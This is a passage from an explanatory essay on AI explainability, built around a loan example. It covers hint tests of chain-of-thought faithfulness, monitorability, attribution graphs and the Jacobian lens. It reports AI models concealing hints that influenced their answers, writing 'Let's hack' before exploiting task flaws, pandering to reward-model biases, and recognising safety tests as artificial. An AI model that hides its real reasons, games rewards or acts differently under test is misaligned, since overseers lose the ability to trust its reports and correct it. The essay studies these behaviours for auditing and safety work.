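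Readable models can also be hard to understand. Finite automata are among the simplest models of computation, and a person can trace one step by step. Yet Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that, for any n, there are tasks for which the smallest automaton has at least 2ⁿ states, while every formal explanation of a decision involves only a small, fixed number of symbols. Tracing the steps also doesn't separate the symbols that mattered from those that didn't. A decision tree with thousands of branches has the same problem, unlike a scorecard with a dozen lines.

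Publishing only part of a readable model does not help either. A generalised additive model adds up one curve per input, such as a curve for income and a curve for time in the job. SHAP recovers each curve's contribution for a given applicant exactly, which makes this about the most favourable case for SHAP. But if the curves can have any number of steps, those contributions are still uninformative about how the model treats other people, so the lender would need to publish the curves themselves.

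The remaining concern is that a scorecard may be less accurate than the network. With thirty loan inputs, the lender can measure the difference by building both and comparing their errors on the same past loans. If the difference is small, the lender has little reason to accept the problems of post-hoc explanation. Replacing the network is harder with raw images and free text, because they don't come as a short list of meaningful inputs for a scorecard.

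## The reasons that language models state for their answers

A lender that wanted to consider free text, such as an applicant's letter explaining a missed payment, would probably use a large language model. Unlike the lender's network, a language model can state its reasons in plain English. If those reasons accurately and completely described how the model reached its decision, a loan officer could check a refusal by reading them.

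### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token in one forward pass, a calculation through a fixed stack of layers, and adds the token to the text it reads on the next pass. A chain of thought is text the model writes in this way before its answer. Earlier models wrote one when a user asked them to think step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

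The written steps can be part of the computation because of how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Results move only upward through the model's layers. A later pass can use results from earlier passes, but a finished result can return to the bottom layer only as text the model has written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before must pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

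A model doesn't need written reasoning as memory to answer an easy question. It may have determined its answer before it writes anything, and the text is then a rationalisation that played no part in producing the answer. The same text can also combine reasoning the model uses with rationalisation. For example, the model might work out an applicant's debt-to-income ratio in writing because it needs the figure, while her postcode, which the text never mentions, changes the decision.

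An explanation that the loan officer requests after the decision cannot have contributed to it. The model generates the explanation from the conversation so far, and there is little reason to expect it to match the earlier calculation unless developers have trained the model specifically to describe its internal features. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it combined a remembered pattern for sums of roughly that size with a separate calculation. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

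### Testing with a planted hint

Researchers usually can't tell which facts shaped a model's answer, so they plant one and see whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the standard procedure. Here it is with a geometry question adapted from Barez and colleagues:

1. Ask the question without a hint. A right triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm; is its perimeter (A) 28, (B) 30, (C) 32 or (D) 34 cm? The model finds that the third side is 13 cm and answers B.
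2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford mathematics professor believes the answer is C.
3. Compare the answers. If the model now answers C, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it answers anything else, leave the case out.
4. Read the text that came before the second answer. If it cites the professor as a reason for choosing C, the model has disclosed the hint. If it simply writes 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, it has not.

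The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers for which the model discloses the influence. If a hint changes 200 out of 1,000 answers and the model mentions the hint in its explanations for 140 of those 200, the rate is 70%.

In the triangle example, a checker could spot the bad addition without knowing anything about the professor, so people can sometimes find an error even when its cause is undisclosed. It is much harder to spot a false step in a page of graduate chemistry, or to say exactly where a loan assessment went wrong.

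### Disclosure rates since 2023

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023. They arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks and that the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

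In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, an automated grader's code, and an answer obtained without permission. According to Young, Claude disclosed the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the rewards in further training led models to exploit hints, the disclosure rate stayed below 2%.

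Both models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each text relied on the hint. By this measure, the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates. Young also scored the texts by searching for telltale words such as "professor" and passing unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

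| Source of the hint | Disclosed, by single judge | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for expert opinion probably arises because a text can name the professor and then seem to reach the professor's answer independently. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. The rate therefore depends heavily on what the researcher counts, and also on the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests blunter hints, an updated model and a broader definition of disclosure as likely reasons, so the difference is not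 evidence that models have become more likely to disclose hints.

Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer that users normally read. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer has much less information than an auditor who can read the whole text.

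More recent models also follow hints without saying so. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could already answer, with a wrong answer planted in the metadata. They measured how often the model gave the planted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. These figures are shares of all questions, so they can't be compared with the disclosure rates above, which are shares of changed answers.

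Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends on where the hint appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, and was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor it. Every model's reasoning included this less often when the information came from a tool (by 8 to 77 percentage points) and when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A lender's assistant that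 fetched an applicant's emails and bank statements would also receive raw material through a tool.

### Whether the text explains the answer

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought explains a model's answer only if the steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and the text includes every relevant cause. Hint tests show that the text can omit causes, and other studies have found chains of thought that fail the other two requirements. In one case, a model calculated the third side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, used the correct value of 13 to get the right perimeter. In another, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a calculation of the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

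Barez and colleagues also offer a reason to expect such failures. A transformer may reach the same answer by several routes in parallel, such as recalling it, calculating it and matching it to similar problems, but a single line of prose can describe at most one of these. The evidence from inside models comes mostly from smaller ones, as the paper acknowledges, and it doesn't establish how often the omitted routes matter. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

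Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false. Working mainly with small models, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so at least some of the failed chains of thought had contributed to the answers. They also ran the same hinted questions repeatedly. When the hint was an expert's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was visual or in metadata.

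The distinction between incomplete and false reasoning is fair, but it offers limited reassurance to someone checking a decision. If the model wrongly relied on the applicant's postcode and its reasoning omits this, the loan officer will miss the fault either way. A lender should probably run the case 16 times, since this takes little compute and may produce a text that mentions the postcode, but only one of those texts came before the actual refusal.

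Another defence is that reasons can be useful even if the model didn't use them. A doctor can check a model's textbook argument for a diagnosis against the patient's results, even if the model reached the diagnosis by recalling a similar case. This works when the argument stands on its own, as a mathematical proof does, but it works less well for a loan decision. "She has changed jobs twice this year" may be true and relevant, but it doesn't show that the applicant's risk of default is 18% rather than 12%, so the loan officer is still relying on the model's unexplained judgement.

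### When a task needs written steps

The case for reading a model's chain of thought is strongest when the model could not have done the task without it. Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes, accept that chains of thought are incomplete but propose using them to catch misbehaviour. Complicated plans require the model to use the text as working memory, so some of the planning has to appear there. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to, and developers usually reward the final answer without grading the reasoning, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

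Dhoot and colleagues tested the first of these points, which earlier work had examined only on Google's Gemini models. They replaced the planted answer with a puzzle such as "(X + D) mod 4". If A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on, this means adding 23 and 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 4, which gives 2, or option C. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell almost to the level expected with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still often gave the answer the puzzle pointed to, but it nearly always wrote out the working. The experiment cannot show whether the other models were unable to solve the puzzle without writing out the steps or were just less inclined to use the result. Most models also needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did.

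Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out a gap in the argument. Written steps may be necessary for the answer without being necessary for the influence that a checker is worried about. They gave models difficult cases of thyroid disease and kept those in which a model answering immediately had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis. For these, they compared how often the model was right with and without a given fact about the patient, such as sex:

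R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the share of correct answers when the fact is present and p₀ the share when it is absent. If a model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, R is 0.2, so sex must have influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. A text that reported important influences would mention sex at least that often. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers and one clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the texts almost never reported these influences.

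A good doctor might also consider a patient's sex, so the influence is not itself a fault. The problem is that nobody reading the text would know about it. The method also can't identify which individual answers were affected, because R describes a whole set of responses.

These findings are compatible with the puzzle results. To follow a puzzle, a model has to spend several consecutive steps on the hint, but a patient's sex can shift the diagnosis in a single pass, or slightly in each of many passes, while the text is about laboratory values. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the text becomes dependable only when the suspect influence needs enough consecutive steps. They have not tested this yet, but if they are right, reading the reasoning is better for catching elaborate fraud than prejudice, because an applicant's sex or postcode can count against her without any written steps.

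The protection that written steps now provide may not last. Korbak and colleagues warn that the text could become less informative if developers grade the reasoning during training, or use designs that do more of the reasoning without writing it down. Dhoot and colleagues found a shift of this kind in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published several stages of its training. After training on example answers, the model didn't mention the hint in 43% of the texts in which it followed one, and it often described its own doubts. After further training on preferred answers, the figure was 57%, and the model more often built a new argument for the hinted answer.

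OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability is lower than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra's ordinary explanations have become less accurate. OpenAI nonetheless concludes that developers need ways to audit models other than reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, had alarmed several safety experts. Their main fear was that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

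### What a checker can infer

A stated reason gives the loan officer something to investigate. If the reason is that the applicant has been in their current job for only four months, she can check that figure against the file, change it to four years and run the case again. If the model still refuses the loan, the short time in the job wasn't decisive, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. If the stated reason is the applicant's sex, she has grounds to stop the decision even before anyone confirms that it affected the answer. But confirming a reason doesn't show that the decision was right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

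How much she can infer from a missing reason depends on how often the model would have stated it. Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that sex affected the refusal, and that the text never mentions sex when sex played no part. If the model discloses such influences 70% of the time, not finding sex mentioned lowers her suspicion to about 3%. If it discloses them 5% of the time, her suspicion only falls to about 9.5%. She will rarely know the true rate. Published rates are mostly for hints planted in exam questions, and the thyroid study suggests that the rate for personal characteristics could be close to zero.

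Asking the same question in different words can expose unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used contradictions between answers to find such reasoning without planting any hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how a model may answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of those answers is wrong, even if the reasons given for it look sensible.

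Agreement across rewordings is weaker evidence. If the lender rewords an application ten times and the model refuses it each time because of "unstable employment", the refusal probably doesn't depend on the wording. But all ten versions contain the same postcode, which could be causing every refusal. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a similar warning from Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests of faithfulness may measure the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its internal workings. The lender would learn more by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the postcode. If the model then approves the loan, the postcode mattered, even though none of the model's ten explanations mentioned it.

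## Explanations drawn from a language model's internal workings

Changing the postcode in a refused loan application and rerunning the model shows whether the postcode mattered, but not how. The model might have linked the area to past defaults, or it might have inferred the applicant's ethnicity from it, and a regulator would care which. A rerun also tests only the facts that someone thinks to change. If the lender runs the model on its own computers, its engineers can instead examine the numbers the model calculated in reaching the refusal. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to turn those numbers into an explanation people can follow. Such an explanation doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself, but the tools used to produce it are only partly accurate.

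### Activations and features

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads the list and adds to its values. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is there. By the last layer, it contains the information the model uses to predict the next token. The values at any point in this process are called the model's activations.

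A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things rather than to one, such as "has missed a payment". The likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, which researchers call superposition.

A tiny example shows how it can work. Suppose a model has only two numbers with which to record three facts about an applicant. It can give each fact its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

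missed payment = (1, 0)
recent move = (−0.5, 0.87)
irregular income = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the missed payment applies, the activation is (1, 0). Reading off a fact means multiplying the activation by that fact's direction, entry by entry, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. This correctly gives 1 for the missed payment and 0 for the other two facts. If the applicant has also moved, the activation is the sum of the two facts' directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right facts still show up, at half strength. If all three apply, the directions cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as only a few facts apply at once. However, neither number in the activation represents a single fact. The first, for example, is 1 for a missed payment and −0.5 for either of the others.

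A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something. In a real model nobody knows these directions in advance, so researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn them. They collect activations from a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to rebuild each one as a sum of features from a large set. A penalty for using many features forces it to find directions that describe each activation with only a few.

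The features come without names, so someone has to label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, and the label can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature they first took to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct the label by running every possible two-digit addition. A feature labelled "unstable employment" has no complete list of cases to check.

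Even a correct label for a feature doesn't explain a decision, because the feature can be active without affecting the result. A postcode feature, for example, will probably be active whenever an application contains a postcode.

### Tracing one answer

To connect features to an output, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, build what they call an attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The method goes like this:

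1. Replace part of the model with readable features. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. The team trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to predict what the MLPs would output.
2. Make the replacement match the original on this prompt. The team records where the original model's attention moved information, holds that fixed, and adds an error term wherever the features miss something. The output is then exactly the same.
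3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one and to the answer.
4. Discard the weaker contributions, and group features that do the same job, such as several that all respond to Texas.
5. Go back to the original model, turn a group of features down or up, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The training in step 1 minimises

Σ (predicted output − true output)² + λ Σ tanh(c × w × a)

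where a is a feature's activation, w is the size of its output weights, and λ and c are settings that the researchers choose. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features. In step 3,

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 1.5 to that feature. Because step 2 holds everything else fixed, the contributions to a feature add up.

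The Dallas graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to "say Austin". It also showed some shortcut reasoning that skipped the Texas step. When the team suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This last test is the most convincing, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain that answer.

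A lender that suspects its model infers applicants' ethnicity from their postcodes could test this by editing the model's internal features. If a graph of the model's computation linked the postcode to a refusal through features labelled as representing an ethnic group, engineers could suppress those features and leave the postcode unchanged. If the model then approved the loan, the inferred ethnicity probably affected the original decision, assuming the label was right. Editing the application could not separate the effect of the inferred ethnicity from other effects of the postcode as cleanly.

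Interventions don't always have the predicted effect. For the sum of 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph showed which features affected the answer, but it couldn't be used to predict exactly how the answer would change without them.

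### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the features don't fully reproduce the model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so very roughly a fifth of the activity it was trained to copy is missing. The error terms in step 2 fill the gap, but nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without error terms. In a test that excluded tokens the original could easily predict, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts.

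The gap is larger for strange inputs. In one example, the team gave a model a garbled request for password-stealing software. The model refused, but the part of the graph covering the garbled words was almost entirely error terms, so the team couldn't trace why. This is a problem for auditors because attempts to misuse a model often look strange.

Holding attention fixed leaves another gap in the graph. The team asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B, and the graph traced this to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on where its attention went. A lender that uses a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse" could easily get a graph with the same gap.

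The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity may explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a name suppresses them. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". To explain why the model makes something up about a person, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive. Similarly, if a model wrongly refuses a loan because it ignored a letter explaining a missed payment, there may be no active feature that reveals the mistake.

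The replacement may also reach its numbers in a different way from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The graphs can therefore suggest where to look, but they aren't accurate enough to rely on without intervening on the model to check them.

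However, interventions can only confirm paths that the graph contains. If engineers find a path from the applicant's sex to the refusal, and suppressing it reverses the decision, they have strong evidence of a fault. If they find no such path, one may still exist in the error terms, the attention, or the connections they discarded. An attribution graph can therefore partly explain a decision and sometimes reveal a fault, but it provides very little evidence that a decision was sound.

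It also takes a lot of work, because even after step 4 a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections for a person to interpret. A lender with forty thousand applications a year could do this for a few disputed cases at most. It would also need access to the model's internals, which it doesn't have if it sends applications to a model over the internet and gets back only text. For popular open-weight models, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

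### Training a model to describe itself

If reading internals takes this much labour, perhaps a model could learn to do the reading. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took the results of existing interpretability tools as the right answers and trained "explainer" models to produce them in words. They wanted to know whether a copy of a model explains that model better than a different model does. The explainers had three tasks:

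- Describe a feature. The explainer receives a feature's direction in place of a word and writes what kind of text activates it.
- Predict the effect of a swap. While a model reads "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
- Predict the effect of a hint. A multiple-choice question ends with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer predicts whether the model's answer would change without it, and to what.

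For the feature descriptions, the model under study was Llama-3.1-8B, and another language model scored each description from 0 to 100 against a reference label. For the other tasks, the model under study was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the figures are the percentage of predictions that were correct in every part. Each model served as the outsider when the other was under study.

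| Task | Trained copy of the same model | Trained outsider | Same model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predict the effect of a swap | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Predict the effect of a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The last column is the most relevant to anyone thinking of simply asking a model what influenced it. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half of them. After training, it did far better than the outsider. The advantage seems to come from similar internals, since close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features about as well as the model itself did. Performance also depends heavily on the model. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the best explainer scored only 57 on feature descriptions.

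It is less clear how much the explainers rely on the internals they are given. When Li and colleagues withheld the swapped activation, the score for predicting swaps fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. Much of the answer was evidently available from the prompt, so a good score doesn't prove that the explainer decoded the activation. A copy of the model may have an advantage even without the activation, because reading the same prompt recreates much of the original's processing.

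Some of the reference labels were also flawed. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 feature descriptions that the judging model had scored at zero and found that only about 27% were plain errors by the explainer. Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5%, mistakes by the judge for 11%, and features that were too rarely active to describe for 18%. One feature, for example, responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but its reference label was about technical terms in computation.

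This suggests that the explainers are better than their scores indicate. But the check covered only descriptions that had failed, so it can't show how often a wrong description got full marks because it agreed with a wrong label. That could well happen when the explainer learned from labels of the same kind. A lender would have to certify the labels before certifying such an explainer.

The hint task is closest to the loan officer's question of whether the decision would have been different without the postcode. The explainer gets about one in six of these predictions wrong, even when the hint is blunt and of a kind it was trained on. The lender can get the actual answer by deleting the postcode and running the model again. Self-description makes more sense for narrowing a search. A long application might contain a hundred statements, and an explainer could suggest which five to delete first.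 Li and colleagues similarly say that in high-stakes uses, people must always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations in the middle of a model into a ranked list of the words they make the model more likely to say, either now or later. The technique needs neither a set of learned features nor an explainer.

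To build the lens, the researchers ask how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ and token t would change the model's final activation at that token or a later one, t′. The answer is a table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian matrix. They average it over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t

Here h stands for the activations. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own last step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging is meant to capture what the model is generally disposed to output when it has this activation, rather than the activation's effect in one particular sentence.

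The lens can show intermediate steps that never appear in the output. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the top words in the lens went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer, and when they swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby one, the model said "Rugby".

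These directions make up only a small part of what the model computes. The researchers split the activations for various concepts into a part that the lens can express, which they call the J-space, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. So what a model can report about itself seems to depend mainly on this small part, which the lens can read.

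The other 93% is the problem for validation. The researchers gave the model passages in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. Its predictions always fit the tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked the model when the events took place. The model had therefore been using the tense without putting it into the J-space. Anthropic also says in a summary of the work that the model still interacts normally when the J-space is blocked, and that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space.

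Similarly, an applicant's sex could influence a refusal without the lens showing it. The lens might well show that a model is deliberately building a case against someone, but a habitual association between certain first names and unreliability might never appear as a word. The thyroid experiment found a similar weakness in written reasoning.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless someone uses an extension of the method, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. The paper compares it with the logit lens, an older and simpler tool that applies the model's last step directly to activations from the middle of the model. The logit lens captured much of the same structure, though less reliably, particularly in earlier layers. An auditor who already uses the logit lens would gain some reliability from the new one but should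 not expect a different kind of evidence.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

The July 2026 paper also applied the lens to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to pander to the biases of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top words. The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

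The researchers also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's activations during a safety test, which suggests that it had recognised the test as artificial. When they removed the directions for those words, previously hidden harmful tendencies sometimes appeared. If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence about what it will do with real applicants. Internal analysis can help detect this recognition, which neither the model's answers nor its written reasoning would reliably reveal.

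Both planted faults suited the lens, because each has an obvious one-word name and involves something like a plan. Recognising a clue is also easier for someone who knows what to look for. A 700-token loan application produces 17,500 ranked lists of words across the 25 layers that the paper samples. The word "bias" might appear in some of them either because the model is prejudiced or because the applicant's letter complains about a biased employer.

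Two successes are also weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a lens that caught only 22% of such faults would still catch two out of two about one time in twenty. To claim with the same confidence that the lens catches at least 90%, auditors would need to plant 29 faults and find all 29, and the faults would have to resemble the ones that worry the lender. As with reasons missing from a model's written text, finding nothing is more reassuring when the detection rate is higher. If the lens never raises a false alarm, finding nothing would lower a suspected 10% chance of a fault to about 1% at a detection rate of 90%, but only to about 8% at a rate of 22%.

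### Internal analysis in a bank

Banks have a professional reason to care about such numbers. In model risk management, a team independent of a model's developers checks the model before use and monitors it afterwards. At least one large bank is exploring internal analysis for monitoring. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), an October 2026 podcast for the trade publication Risk.net, two quantitative analysts at Barclays discussed their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The podcast is a sign of interest from a regulated firm, but it isn't evidence that the method catches faults. That would require testing the method on known faults.

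Monitoring is a more modest aim than explaining or validating individual decisions, and probably suits current tools better. A bank could record how active a few hundred chosen features are across all its loan decisions and investigate when the pattern shifts. If features related to nationality suddenly became more active in refusals, its analysts would know to rerun some of those applications with the nationality changed, even without a complete account of the model. Missing some faults would be tolerable as long as the bank kept its other checks.

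The bank would still have to show that monitoring the model's internal features was worth the effort. It already knows every applicant's postcode and every decision, so it can count refusals by area each week without examining the model's internal workings. A fair test would be to plant various faults in copies of the model, from subtle biases to elaborate schemes, and compare how many each method caught and how many false alarms it raised. Feature monitoring would be justified if it caught faults that the weekly count missed. For example, a model might infer nationality from the wording of applicants' letters, and the bank couldn't count refusals by nationality if it didn't record it.

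## Whether people find errors with the help of explanations

Whatever method produces an explanation, someone usually has to read it and notice that something is wrong. A loan officer might see from an accurate chart that a blank phone field raised an applicant's predicted risk, and still approve the refusal because she assumes there is a good reason for this. Researchers measure how often this happens by showing people a model's outputs, some of them wrong, and comparing people who see explanations with people who don't.

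### Agreement and accuracy

The usual goal in this research is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Accepting an incorrect output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance.

Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 of the network's recommendations. A careful manual review would uphold 70 of them and reverse the other 30.

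| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts (of 70) | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations she accepts (of 30) | 10 | 20 |
| Total she accepts | 60 | 80 |
| Correct judgements | 50 + 20 = 70 | 60 + 10 = 70 |

With explanations, she agrees with the network far more often, but she is right no more often than before and misses twice as many errors. She would also score 70 by accepting every output without reading it. If the network were right 90 times out of 100, accepting everything would score 90, so an explanation that only made her trust the network more could raise her accuracy even if she stopped catching errors. An experiment therefore has to count the errors people catch separately from the correct outputs they accept.

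*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by outcomes. If two borrowers with identical applications get the same recommendation, and one repays while the other defaults, it makes little sense to say that the officer relied on the network appropriately in only one case. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether she accepted its advice when she had reason to expect it to do better than she would. This standard is fairer to the officer, but anyone who wants to know whether her approval is a useful check still has to count the errors she missed.

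Even before language models were widely used, experiments found that explanations could make wrong outputs look better. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), people rated how correct a network's classifications were. When they also saw examples meant to explain a classification, their average rating of the wrong ones rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.82, while right ones stayed at about 4.7. Explanations did not help a very inaccurate classifier in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). That study highlighted the words that had led a classifier to call a tweet offensive, and even faithful highlights did not increase trust in a classifier that was wrong 97% of the time. But participants had already judged the same tweets themselves, so they could see the mistakes without help.

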